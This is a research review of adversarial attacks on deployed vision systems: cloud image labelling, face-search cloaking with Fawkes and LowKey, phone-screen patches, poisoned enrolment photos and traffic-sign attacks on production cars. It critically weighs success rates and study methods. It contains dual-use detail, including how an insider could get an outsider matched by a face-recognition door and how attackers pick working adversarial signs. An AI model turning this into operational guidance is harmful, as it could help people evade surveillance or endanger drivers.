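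Knowing whether a patch works through occlusion or through an adversarial effect helps predict how it will perform on another system. An occlusion effect does not depend on the attacker's surrogate, so it should carry over to any model that handles covered faces badly, and a scarf might work as well. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that covering the face would usually give simpler and stronger anonymity. An adversarial effect depends on features that the surrogate and the target share, which may or may not remain after a vendor retrains its model.

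### Few wearers and cooperative conditions

The glasses trial had three wearers, the patch trial had ten and the paint trial had 20. If an attack works for three out of three randomly chosen people, it could still work for as little as 37% of the population, at the 95% confidence level, because 0.37³ ≈ 0.05. If it works for ten out of ten, the lower limit is 74%.

Taking more photographs of the same people adds little evidence. In 16 of Cohen and Sharif's 18 white-box impersonation attempts, either at least nine of the ten photographs succeeded or at most one did, so their 180 photographs are closer to 18 independent observations than to 180.

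The wearers also cooperated with the camera. They faced it in the infrared trial, turned only slightly in the patch trial and stood in constant office light in the projector trial. The paint trial included profiles and raised and lowered chins, but kept the lighting consistent. These conditions are less artificial for verification than for street surveillance, because a traveller at a gate also faces the camera, although a projector would be conspicuous in an arrivals hall.

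Most of the targets were open-source models, and ArcFace and FaceNet appear repeatedly. None of the glasses, patch, paint or projector trials reported results from a complete system with its own camera, threshold and spoof detection.

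## Black-box tests of commercial face recognition and image services

A commercial product returns only its answer, which may be a list of labels, a similarity score or a name, whereas researchers using an open model such as ArcFace can read the embedding and set the threshold themselves. The company can also change the product's model at any time. Tests of commercial products are closer to the conditions an outside attacker faces, but their results are harder to score and repeat.

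### Object and gender labels from four cloud services

In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) attacked the cloud services Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud), Baidu Cloud, AWS Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision. They tested two tasks, labelling everyday objects and classifying faces as male or female, though Google's service did not offer the second. They combined nine attack algorithms with surrogates of different architectures, depths and training methods, which gave 180 settings. For each task, they altered the same 200 photographs under every setting, producing 36,000 adversarial examples.

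Ordinary accuracy measures do not work well for cloud image services. A laboratory classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so researchers can count how often its top label, or one of its top five, is correct. A cloud service returns several labels from its own, much larger vocabulary. For a photograph of a baseball, AWS returned "Sports" with 91.7% confidence, "Sphere" with 86.7% and "Baseball" with 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but scoring only the top label would count this as an error even though nobody had attacked the image. For a picture of the digit zero, AWS returned "Text", "Number" and "Symbol" but not the digit.

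Mao and colleagues therefore used each service's responses to the unaltered photographs to list acceptable labels for each of ten object classes. They ignored labels with a confidence below 50% on AWS and Google, and below 10% on Aliyun and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. They counted an image as misclassified if the remaining labels included no acceptable one for the true object, and as matched if the response included a label for the wrong class predicted by the surrogate. These measures correspond roughly to untargeted and targeted success, but an image can meet both or only one. For example, an image is matched but not misclassified if the response contains labels for both the true object and the wrong one.

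The table gives the average rates for attacks made with ResNet surrogates, which are the rates an attacker could expect from choosing one of those settings at random.

| Service | Object misclassified | Surrogate's wrong label returned | Woman classified as a man | Man classified as a woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% | not offered | not offered |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
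| AWS | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

The rates include any mistakes a service would have made without an attack. If a gender classifier errs on 3% of ordinary photographs, a rate of 3.6% is hardly evidence that an attack worked. Mao and colleagues also warn against ranking the companies by these numbers, which depend on ten object classes, hand-made lists of labels and different confidence cut-offs.

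An attacker who chooses the attack method and surrogate well does better than the average. The single-step gradient attack, which moves every pixel value by the full ε, caused about 12 percentage points more misclassification than Carlini and Wagner's method, which looks for the smallest change that fools the surrogate. The researchers' regression implies that single-step attacks made on a 16-layer VGG surrogate would succeed on about 45% of images on Google and 29% on AWS.

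Random noise also beat the average attack. Mao and colleagues raised or lowered every pixel value by 0.1, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, and drew new random patterns until one fooled the surrogate or they had tried 1,000. The resulting images caused misclassification rates of 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Aliyun and 16.5% on AWS. The researchers conclude that the overall size of a change,

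‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²),

matters more than the largest change to any one pixel. Overall size had a correlation of more than 0.8 with misclassification, compared with at most 0.41 for the max norm. For a given ε, the overall size is greatest when every pixel moves by the full amount, as it does in both the single-step attack and the random noise.

Some of the success in the table may come from ordinary image damage rather than transfer. Heavy noise makes a photograph harder to label even if it exploits nothing that the surrogate and the service share, just as a plain patch hides part of a face. Testing the services with noise of the same size that was not selected on a surrogate would separate the two effects.

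### Which laboratory conclusions held

Single-step attacks transferred better than attacks that repeat the step many times, as earlier laboratory work had found. Mao and colleagues suggest that attacks are less likely to transfer when they use too much information about the surrogate.

Liu and colleagues found in 2016 that targeted examples rarely transfer, but this held only in part. The surrogate's wrong label appeared in 3% to 10% of responses, which is low but not negligible. However, the measure is lenient, because broad labels such as "sports" for a baseball counted as matches, and the label could appear anywhere in the response if it was above the confidence cut-off.

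The advice to use simple surrogates did not hold in tests by Mao and colleagues. The depth of a ResNet surrogate made no clear difference to object labelling. Among VGG surrogates with 11, 13, 16 and 19 layers, the 16-layer one did best, by about 8 percentage points. These results do not quite contradict Demontis and colleagues, because they define a model's complexity by how much its loss varies, while Mao and colleagues count layers and parameters. An earlier laboratory study had favoured VGG networks over other surrogates, but no architecture did best across the cloud services.

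In object labelling, pretraining surrogates on a larger collection of images raised targeted success by about 2 percentage points but lowered untargeted success by about the same amount, even though it made the surrogates more accurate. An attacker therefore can't treat similarity to the target as a single quantity that improves every attack as it rises.

Attackers often require a large gap between the surrogate's raw scores for the wrong label and the next most likely one, but a larger gap did not reliably make attacks on AWS or Aliyun more successful. The gap between the corresponding probabilities predicted success much better, probably because raw scores depend on the scale of a network's parameters.

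All these results describe the services as they were in or before 2022. The rates also do not apply to commercial vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in sentences. Because these models do not return a list of labels and confidence scores, a researcher has to decide for each question which answers count as errors. A model may answer one question about an altered photograph incorrectly and another correctly.

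### Fawkes and LowKey on commercial face search

Fawkes and LowKey let people alter their photographs before posting them, in case companies collect the photographs from the web for a face recognition gallery. Users hope that a later, unaltered picture of their undisguised face, perhaps from a street camera, will not match the altered ones.

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, call the alteration a cloak. For each photograph x, their program takes a photograph x_T of another person whose embedding is very different, and solves

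minimise ‖Φ(x_T) − Φ(x + δ)‖, subject to D(x, x + δ) < ρ,

where Φ is the surrogate embedding model, D measures the visible difference and ρ limits it. A company that stores the result has the user's name attached to an embedding that resembles someone else's.

Shan and colleagues collected 82 photographs of one member of their team. They uploaded 50 to Microsoft's Azure Face, Amazon's Rekognition and the Chinese service Face++, then tested whether each service recognised the person in the other 32, which were unaltered. With ordinary cloaks on the uploaded photographs, Azure failed on all 32, Rekognition on 34% and Face++ on none. The 100% success the paper reports against all three services came from a second set of cloaks, computed on a surrogate hardened with adversarial training. This fits the later finding in *Defense That Attacks* that hardened models produce attacks that transfer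 better.

All 32 searches involved the same person. An attack that works for one randomly chosen person could still work for as little as 5% of the population, by the calculation used above for the glasses and patch trials.

Cherepanova and colleagues, who made LowKey, objected that the gallery in this test contained only 50 images. They also objected that the cloaks were visible and that Shan and colleagues had counted only first-place matches, although police often review a longer list. In their own test on Azure, with a gallery of 530 celebrities, the service ranked the right person first in 90.5% of searches without protection, 74.2% with Fawkes and 0.1% with LowKey. Fawkes also did poorly in their test on Rekognition.

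The size of the gallery cannot by itself explain why Fawkes did so much worse the second time. A larger gallery should help the user. In laboratory tests, Shan and colleagues found that protection rose from 68% to over 99% as the number of people a model had to distinguish grew from two to more than six. The small gallery more likely limited what the test could measure. If it contained only the team member, every failure to identify that person meant that the service had rejected a weak match, and the test could not show whether the person would have come first in a ranked list.

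The LowKey paper's claim that the tool reduces both services' accuracy below 1% refers to first-place matches and does not cover full-size photographs. Cherepanova and colleagues tested those separately, with ten people who had an average of 17 stored photographs each.

| Protection of full-size photographs | Rekognition, first place | Rekognition, top 50 | Azure, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 98.5% | 86.0% |
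| LowKey, weakest setting | 63.0% | 94.5% | 75.5% |
| LowKey, strongest setting | 11.0% | 32.5% | 0.0% |

The researchers attribute the weaker protection to the services' face detection, alignment and resizing, which affect large images more. The same steps weakened attacks in the digital experiments on open models.

Rekognition's top-50 rate also depends on the number of stored photographs, because each one gives the search another chance of a match. At the strongest setting, the rate fell from 32.5% to 11% when there were five photographs per person instead of about 17. JPEG compression made little difference, raising the top-50 rate in the main Rekognition test only from 2.4% to 3.8%.

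### A cloak cannot change after a company copies the photograph

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, raised an objection that applies even to a cloak that works perfectly on the day of posting. The user chooses the alteration once, but a company that copies the photograph can keep it and try every recognition model that appears afterwards. Let S be the set of models available to the company at some later date. The cloak still protects the user only if

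cos(f(x + δ), f(r)) < τ_f for every model f in S,

where r is a new photograph of the user and τ_f is the threshold for that model. The company needs just one exception. Suppose that every new generation of models has an independent 80% chance of being vulnerable to the cloak. After five generations, the probability that the cloak has worked against all of them is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

An attacker who wears an adversarial pattern in front of a camera can design it to suit the model the operator has already installed. The attacker loses this advantage if the operator keeps the video and searches it again with a better model.

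Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the argument on photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 runs, they altered all the posted photographs of one person and counted how often a model failed to recognise that person in unaltered photographs. The first release of Fawkes, from July 2020, gave substantial protection only against the model used to design it. An update in April 2021 defeated several older models but not MagFace, a face recognition model from March 2021. LowKey, released in January 2021, defeated MagFace and all the other conventional face models.

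LowKey failed against a version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to relate pictures to text, that the researchers had adapted to faces. This version misidentified people who used LowKey in 16% of searches, compared with about 8% for people who did not. The models that defeated the cloaking tools were not always newer than the tools, since CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey, and MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update. But they differed from the models that the tools' designers had attacked, and a company can wait until such a model exists.

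In an experiment covering a longer period, researchers used four models that were current in 2015 to make adversarial examples from everyday photographs, then tested them on later models. A model from December 2015 correctly classified only 8% of the altered images, compared with 76% of the unaltered ones. A model from October 2020 correctly classified 57% of the altered images and 83% of the unaltered ones.

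A company can also use the cloaking tools itself to train a model that resists them, rather than wait for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran Fawkes and LowKey on photographs of other celebrities and trained a model to assign the altered and unaltered versions to the same person. Before this training, the cloaks caused the model to fail in 55% to 77% of searches. Afterwards, people who used them were no harder to recognise than anyone else. The researchers also trained a detector that distinguished altered from unaltered photographs with 99.8% accuracy. A company could use such a detector to discard the altered pictures and rely on any others it had collected.

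Shan and colleagues acknowledged that Fawkes was not future-proof, but they expected cloaks to improve along with recognition systems. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues replied that an improved cloak does not protect a photograph that a company has already copied. They protected half of a person's photographs with the old version of Fawkes and half with the new one. The new version could defeat the model when used alone, but with this mixture the model failed in only 6% of searches, because the old photographs were enough to identify the person. Even one unaltered photograph online greatly reduced the protection.

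These tests used research models, not commercial services. The photographs were already aligned and the researchers counted only first-place matches, both of which made it easier for the cloaks to protect their users.

Later studies give little reason to rely on Fawkes or LowKey now. The digital experiments showed that LowKey can fail just because a company uses a different face detector. The newer attack by Parlayıcı and colleagues worked well against recent open models, so it may help someone who posts a photograph today, until a company adopts a model that resists it. Photographs cloaked with Fawkes in 2020 probably have little protection left.

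### A phone screen in front of a face camera

Testing an attack on a commercial face recognition camera covers more of the system than uploading an image file does, because the camera has its own lens, face detector and decision rule. *From Pixels to Reality* (March 2026) tested an attack called DiPA on an off-the-shelf camera. Volunteers displayed an adversarial patch on a phone held near the mouth while the camera tried to identify them.

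The researchers computed each patch from the volunteer's own photograph, using ArcFace, CosFace and MagFace as surrogates. A phone screen shows much finer detail than the 112-by-112-pixel images these models accept, so they kept a high-resolution patch and reduced it at each step by taking the median of neighbouring pixels. They made one version with the smoothness penalty used for printed glasses and one without it.

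For each attack, five volunteers each tried five patches, five times per patch. The researchers used the phone in the same way to display three earlier attacks. They also used Face++ and MobileFaceNet, an open model, to score the similarity between the patched and unpatched faces. Lower scores were better for the attacker.

| Attack | Dodging on the camera | Similarity on Face++ | Similarity on MobileFaceNet |
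|---|---|---|---|
| DiPA with smoothing | 56% | 0.755 | 0.15 |
| DiPA without smoothing | 48% | 0.777 | 0.17 |
| AdvMask | 28% | 0.784 | 0.30 |
| FaceOff | 24% | 0.787 | 0.26 |
| Sibling-Attack | 24% | 0.804 | 0.20 |

The smoothed patches did better on all three systems, although the researchers had expected smoothing to matter less on a screen than in print. Coarser patterns also survived cropping and compression better in the digital experiments, and a camera may blur fine detail on a screen in a similar way.

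The camera results look much stronger than the Face++ scores. DiPA without smoothing lowered the Face++ score by only 0.007 more than AdvMask did, but its dodging rate on the camera was 20 percentage points higher. If the volunteers' scores on the camera were close to its threshold, a small additional drop could have pushed many below it. The camera's model may also resemble the surrogates more than Face++ does. The paper gives no threshold for Face++, so it is unclear whether any of the attacks would have prevented a match there.

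The 125 trials per attack overstate the evidence, because they come from only five people and 25 patches. All five dodging rates are multiples of 4%, as expected from a count of 25 patches, while 125 separate trials would allow steps of 0.8%. Perhaps the five trials of each patch usually had the same outcome, or the researchers counted each patch once. Counted by patch, smoothed DiPA succeeded with 14 of 25 and AdvMask with seven. If the two attacks were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur in about one comparison in twelve. This calculation treats the patches as independent, although each volunteer used five of them.

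The comparison also puts the earlier attacks at a disadvantage. AdvMask was designed for a printed face mask and Sibling-Attack was a digital attack on image files, so neither suited a small, bright screen near the mouth. To check that the attack did not work merely by covering part of the face, the researchers had people hold up a black screen, a white screen or a random pattern. They report that the camera still identified these people, but give no success rates for these controls.

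The camera still detected a face during the attacks, so the dodging was not a failure of face detection. To dodge a watchlist camera this way, though, a person would have to walk past holding a phone to their mouth. The researchers reported their findings to the manufacturer but did not test its proprietary defences. The 56% is therefore the rate at which one unnamed camera failed to recognise five cooperative people, and spoof detection is not known to have affected it.

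### Printed meshes and altered enrolment photographs

Attacks worn on the face also have to avoid raising people's suspicion. Yang and colleagues presented AT3D at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023. They computed an adversarial texture on a 3D mesh, printed the mesh and placed it on the attacker's face. They adjusted the coefficients of a 3D face model instead of individual pixels, so they had far fewer quantities to optimise. Huang (2025), in *AdvFaceGAN*, considers AT3D the most effective of the attacks that change only part of a face, but objects that the edges of the mask are clearly visible.

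A mesh has real depth, unlike a phone screen or a sheet of paper. This depth might help against a camera that measures it, but only if the mesh also reproduces the shape of the enrolled person's face. The mesh does not need to match that shape to mislead a model that uses colour photographs.

AdvFaceGAN does not require the attacker to wear anything on his face. In Huang's scenario, an employee wants to help an outsider enter a building where staff can submit photographs online for the face recognition system. The employee submits an altered picture that the system matches to both of them. The employee can still get in as usual, and the outsider can walk up to the camera with his bare face, so a spoof detector at the door would be checking an ordinary living face.

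Let a and b be the embeddings of the employee and the outsider. The submitted picture x′ has to satisfy two conditions:

cos(f(x′), a) > τ and cos(f(x′), b) > τ.

The embeddings a and b of two strangers are roughly perpendicular, so an embedding halfway between them has a cosine of roughly 1/√2, or 0.71, with each, far above a threshold such as 0.30. New photographs of either person would score lower because of differences in pose and light, but the margin allows for some loss. An ordinary impersonation pattern often has to move the embedding most of the way to another person's, whereas this one has to move it only halfway.

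To produce the picture, Huang trains a generator, a network that adds faint changes to the outsider's photograph. A second network penalises unnatural results, and several surrogate face models measure the picture's similarity to both people. In the paper's example on Aliyun, the outsider's unaltered face scored below 15% against three stored photographs of the employee. The altered picture scored 72%, 73% and 69% against the same photographs. Aliyun recommends a score of at least 69% before adding a picture to a person's record. A new photograph of the outsider then scored 70% against the altered picture, just above the default search threshold of 67.87%.

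These margins are thin enough that a threshold of 75% would have blocked this example both at enrolment and at the door, though it would also reject more genuine photographs. Huang reports better success rates than earlier methods on services from Tencent, Aliyun and Face++, and expects the altered pictures to pass an administrator's review. But the altered picture is a slightly changed photograph of the outsider. It may look natural and still look like the outsider, so an administrator who knows the employee, or compares the new picture with the old ones, might well notice. An employer could also prevent this attack by taking the photographs itself.

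### Products that change between tests

Tests of the same product can produce contradictory results. In the 2020 Fawkes test, hardened cloaks prevented every match on Azure and Rekognition. In the LowKey study, published in January 2021, both services still put the right person first in about three-quarters of searches against Fawkes. The studies used different people, photographs and galleries, any of which could explain the difference. The services' models may also have changed between the tests, which can no longer be ruled out because neither paper gives their version numbers.

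A cloud company can replace its model without changing the product's name or the way customers connect to it. According to Mao and colleagues, Amazon states that its service continues to learn from new data. An update may stop an attack the company has never heard of, as MagFace did with Fawkes, or make the service more vulnerable to an attack that used to fail. The failure of ordinary Fawkes cloaks against Face++ in 2020 is therefore out of date, as are the successes.

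Tests of physical products can also be hard to repeat. *From Pixels to Reality* does not name the camera it tested, so other researchers can't buy the same model and repeat the test. Even if they could identify it, the manufacturer might have updated the camera's software after learning of the attack.

Researchers can keep such results useful for longer by recording the date, the threshold and any version number shown, and keeping both the altered and unaltered images. Resubmitting both sets later would show whether a change in the attack's success rate comes from better resistance or from a general change in accuracy. Mao and colleagues published their code and results, which others can use as a starting point for repeating the object-labelling tests on the services' current versions.

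## Vehicle tests: traffic-sign attacks on production cars

Many new cars read traffic signs with a front-facing camera and show the result on the dashboard. Outsiders see only that result, as with a cloud service, but researchers can test the whole system by putting up an altered sign and driving past it. The car's own camera takes the pictures, its software processes them, and the display shows whether the attack worked.

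*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) tested production cars against traffic-sign attacks that had already succeeded on research models. It provides the most direct comparison available between laboratory and deployed success rates.

### Three published attacks on four cars

A hiding attack adds a pattern to a real sign so that the car fails to report it. The researchers chose three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE. None had public code, so the researchers rebuilt all three after consulting the original authors. The rebuilt versions did not perform exactly as the originals had. The researchers computed each attack on two surrogate models: YOLO v5, which finds and labels objects in one pass, and Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions of the image and then labels them.

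The four cars were 2023 or 2024 models from popular US brands. One read only STOP signs, two read only speed limits and one read both, which gave five functions to attack. With three attacks and two surrogates, there were 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination in three drives at 5 mph across an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each drive started beyond the roughly 50 metres at which the cars detected ordinary signs.

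An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a STOP sign or while passing a 25 mph limit sign. The later time applied to speed limits because all three cars that recognized them displayed them only then. The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every drive.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Successful combinations on the cars |
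|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks targeted the STOP-sign function of the same car and worked on all three drives. RP2 succeeded only when computed on Faster R-CNN, and SIB only when computed on YOLO v5. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit function. The laboratory results did not even rank the attacks correctly, since the attack with the best laboratory record never worked in the vehicle tests and the one with the worst record did.

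The 6.67% is the success rate for someone who picks a combination at random. An attacker who could try all six altered signs on a car would have fooled one function out of five.

Covering part of a sign might hide it without any adversarial effect. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), researchers stuck plain, unoptimised red film on a Tesla Model X's camera, and the car stopped detecting a stop sign. The rooftop results are harder to explain this way because four other altered STOP signs did not fool the car that RP2 and SIB fooled, so altering the sign was not enough alone. Ordinary stickers of the same size and position would have been a better control.

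The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it includes all sales by five brands, while the test covered only one model from each of four brands, and a brand may use different systems in different models.

### What the laboratory figure measured

The original papers' results are based on video frames, while the cars' results are based on whole drives. The 89.8% comes from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which introduced FTE. The paper tested a 40 km/h sign, made to official specifications with the adversarial pattern on it, by filming it with phone cameras from up to 30 metres away and running the videos through four detectors that had not been used to design the pattern. The sign was missing from the output in 95.0%, 95.4%, 71.0% and 97.6% of frames, an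 average of 89.8%.

All four detectors were trained on the same dataset of Chinese traffic signs as the surrogate. This probably made transfer easier than it would be to a production car, because carmakers' training data are private and may be quite different.

*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that a new car failed to display the limit after passing the altered sign. It does not name the car or say how many times the researchers drove past. The rooftop test did not reproduce this result on any of its four cars, but those cars may have had different systems from the new car.

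### Cars that remember a sign

The rooftop researchers suspected that the cars' software remembered signs the camera could no longer see. To test this, they parked each car, showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds before driving past where it had stood.

Three of the four cars behaved as though the sign were still there, even after a minute. A speed limit appeared on the display as the car passed the empty spot, while a STOP sign stayed on the display until the car reached it. Ordinary object tracking, which links detections from one frame to the next, typically keeps a lost object for no more than three seconds. The researchers call this behaviour spatial memorisation, meaning that the car stores the sign and its position until it has passed that position, however long that takes. This design makes sense because a new speed limit applies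 from the sign onwards.

Memory makes a hiding attack harder, because a single detection anywhere on the approach can undo it. It makes an appearing attack, which causes the car to report a sign that does not exist, easier, because one false detection is enough. The all-frames and any-frame rules from the earlier calculations therefore apply to hiding and appearing attacks, respectively, over a stretch of road.

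To calculate the effect, divide the approach into n segments. Let hᵢ be the hiding attack's success rate in segment i, and aᵢ the appearing attack's. If the segments are independent, the system-level rates are

SysHA = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ

SysAA = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − aₙ).

In the paper's example, a hiding attack and an appearing attack have the same average success rate per frame but opposite system-level results. Each attack never works in the first of two segments and always works in the second, so its average is 50%. The hiding attack's system-level success rate is 0 × 1 = 0, because the car detects the real sign in the first segment and keeps it in memory. The appearing attack's rate is 1 − (1 − 0)(1 − 1) = 1, because the car detects the false sign in the second segment and keeps that in memory.

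*Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* reports a test filmed from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h, in which the hiding attack succeeded in 96.48% of 824 frames and failed in about 29. If those 29 frames were consecutive and the detector read the sign in all of them, they would last almost one second at 30 frames a second, about as long as the shortest exposure that the rooftop cars remembered. A car with this kind of memory might then display the limit despite the attack's high success rate. The appearing attack had a lower success rate, 60.48% of 630 frames, but that still amounts to about 381 false detections.

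When the rooftop researchers rescored hiding attacks on research models this way, the success rate fell from 39.1% per frame to 12.6% at system level.

### Memory cannot be the whole cause

Memory of earlier detections does not seem to be the main reason the attacks failed. The car without this memory should then have been the easiest to fool, but none of the six altered STOP signs fooled it on any of its 18 drives. The car that was fooled did have a memory, so RP2 and SIB must have hidden the sign from it for practically the whole approach. Otherwise, it would have stored a detection.

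Two features of the tests weaken this comparison. The memory test hid signs for at least 20 seconds, so the car that seemed to have no memory could still have had one that lasted less than 20 seconds. A STOP-sign attack also counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it, so a brief detection may have been enough to defeat the attack even without memory.

The rescoring also suggests that memory explains only part of the gap. It cut success rates on research models to about a third of what they had been. A similar cut to the original papers' 51.6% would leave about 17%, or five successful combinations out of 30, but the researchers found two. The calculation is rough because the two sets of rates come from different experiments, and with so few successes, the difference between five and two could be chance.

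Poor transfer is the obvious additional explanation. The car makers' models may rely on features that neither surrogate learned. If so, the attacks would fail in every segment and memory would hardly matter. Imperfect reproduction of the attacks may also have contributed. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* presents memory only as one possible major factor.

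Researchers could partly separate these causes by parking a car at several distances from an altered STOP sign and clearing its memory between positions. If the car read the sign at every distance, the pattern did not transfer. If it read the sign at only one or two, the attack probably worked at the other distances but failed overall because the car remembered the sign.

The low speed probably also made the sign harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than three at 40 mph, so the rooftop cars had about eight times as long to detect the sign at least once.

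### How much 90 drives can establish

Three failed drives are weak evidence that an attack rarely works on a given combination. If an attack succeeds on a share p of drives, and the drives are independent, it fails three times in a row with probability (1 − p)³. This probability stays above 5% until p reaches about 63%, so an attack that works on more than half of drives could still fail all three by chance. For the two combinations that worked every time, the true success rate could be as low as 37%, as with the three wearers in the glasses trial.

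According to the paper, statistical significance cannot be calculated for a single combination, because all three drives had the same result and the variance is zero. The limits above can be calculated even when the variance is zero, but they are so wide that the practical conclusion is much the same.

FTE failed on all 30 of its drives. If the drives were independent, its true success rate would be below about 10%. They probably were not, because each of the 30 combinations tested either worked every time or never worked, so repeating a drive with the same printed sign, car and sunshine seems to have added almost no information. Counting each of FTE's ten combinations once raises the limit to about 26%, still far below 89.8%.

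Across all three attacks, two of 30 combinations succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 22%. The 51.6% therefore does not carry over to these cars. The share of car models that are vulnerable is much less certain. One function out of five could be fooled, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from below 1% to about 72%.

### A car fooled by carefully selected signs

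An older test had a much higher success rate. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make the speed-sign reader of one production car misread limits on a test track in Israel, for example to read 50 km/h as 100. Their patterns used only shades of grey, so that people might mistake them for wear or sun damage.

The researchers expected fewer than 5% of attacks to transfer to an unknown car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they displayed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and photographed them from 7 to 15 metres away at various angles. They then ran the photographs through a second classifier that they had not used to design the patterns. To avoid counting ordinary errors as successful attacks, they also photographed the unaltered version of each sign and ignored any view in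 which the classifier misidentified it.

Only about 100 candidates fooled the second classifier in more than 90% of the remaining views. The researchers narrowed these down by hand, printed the best and put them up around the track among unaltered signs. Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car. Those that worked did so on almost every lap, at speeds between 30 and 70 km/h and at different times of day.

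The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had already passed a demanding selection. Suppose the researchers printed 30 of the original 1,500 candidates and 12 worked. If all the discarded candidates would have failed, the success rate for the original 1,500 would be 0.8%. The true rate could be higher, because some of the discarded signs might have worked, but nobody tested them on the car. The lower rate may not matter to an attacker, who needs only one working sign and can do the selection at home.

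Morgulis and colleagues also counted outcomes differently from the rooftop test. If the car did not react to a sign, they scored the attack as a failure because they considered ignoring a suspicious sign a valid response. Under the rooftop test's scoring, the same result would have been a successful hiding attack. Some signs made the system freeze for about a minute, and they scored these as successes although the car had not misread anything.

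The two studies are therefore compatible, since one tested published attacks on several cars without adapting them, while the other searched for signs that would work and tested them on a single car. Even when the average success rate is low, an attacker who is willing to search may still find a sign that works against a particular product.

### Signs that are not there

The formulas for memory predict that appearing attacks will work better on real cars than hiding attacks, and published tests support this. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) used an image generator to make pictures that a machine, but not a person, was meant to recognize as stop signs. A Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of the printed pictures as stop signs.

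*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent test on two production cars. The method, DiffSign, also uses an image generator, but guides it to produce images that a surrogate detector classifies as a chosen sign. The images were printed as posters 60 centimetres square that resemble street art or advertisements. On a sunny afternoon, the researchers placed posters in front of the cars or to the side, drove past ten times for each arrangement, and watched the display. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign on 97% of drives. Between drives, the researchers moved the car away and made sure its memory was clear, so that a detection could not carry over to the next drive.

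The laboratory figure was a fair guide in this case. In sunshine, the 5 km/h poster had fooled Faster R-CNN in 84% of frames, although its designers had not used that model to create it. With memory, a much lower rate might be enough. DiffSign's STOP-sign poster fooled the surrogate in only 47.8% of frames at night, and Ma and colleagues argue that memory could raise this to 100% at system level. They did not try that poster on the cars or test the cars at night.

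A picture that resembles the real sign might fool a car without any adversarial effect. Ma and colleagues asked 121 people whether they saw a real sign of the relevant kind. For genuine signs, 90% said yes, compared with 21% for DiffSign's pictures and 68% for one version of the earlier generator attack, which left the word "STOP" visible. Ordinary resemblance may therefore account for some of the Tesla's detections. DiffSign's optimisation clearly mattered in digital tests, where success with the speed-limit picture fell to 0.3% without the part of the objective aimed at the detector. The car tests did not include a comparable control poster.

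The two tests used different attacks, signs and cars, so the gap between 97% for appearing and 6.67% for hiding does not measure the effect of memory. Both tests recorded only what the dashboard displayed, and neither let the car brake in response. A driver may ignore a false 5 km/h limit on the display. In a simulator, DiffSign made a car stop in all ten trials. An older appearing attack never did, because the car recognised its pattern only at close range, too late to act on it.

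Several other recent studies describe vehicle attacks as physical without testing a production car. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) printed altered signs on A4 paper and tested photographs of them on laboratory classifiers. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) filmed a pedestrian from a moving car, but ran the video through the researchers' own detector. The detector reliably found the pedestrian when he held blank paper as a control, and missed him when he held the adversarial patch. *Beyond Crash* (2026) used a simulator and a DonkeyCar, a small model car, to test whether changing patches displayed on the back of one vehicle could steer the vehicle behind it. These experiments test whether a pattern still works when seen through a camera and with some movement, but only on models the researchers chose.

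### From road signs to faces

Hiding a road sign from a car that remembers signs is difficult because a single frame in which the car detects the sign can defeat the attack. A wanted person trying to evade face recognition on a street camera has much the same problem. An attacker using a false sign may need the car to detect it in only one frame, much as an impersonator needs only one match at a gate that accepts any matching frame. None of the cars limited the number of failed attempts, whereas a phone does.

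The all-or-nothing results probably also apply to vision systems outside cars. VeriLook, the commercial face-recognition program disturbed by radio interference, failed in every frame for some people and in none for others. If an attack's success depends mostly on the product, researchers with a fixed number of tests would learn more by spreading them across products than by repeating them on one.

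The 6.67% figure does not carry over to face recognition. A sign reader chooses among a few dozen standard designs, while the result of an attack on face recognition also depends on the operator's threshold. Signs are flat and rigid, and an attacker can print one at full size and leave it in place. A face turns, changes expression and covers only part of the body, and the person has to be present during the attack. The sign tests are also weak evidence of how hard impersonation is. For DiffSign to succeed, the cars had to report one of a handful of common signs, whereas an impersonator has to resemble one particular stranger closely enough to pass a strict threshold.

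Face recognition products may also check whether the face in front of the camera is real. The two cars that registered a poster as a speed limit evidently had no effective equivalent for signs.

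## Standard tests of spoof detection

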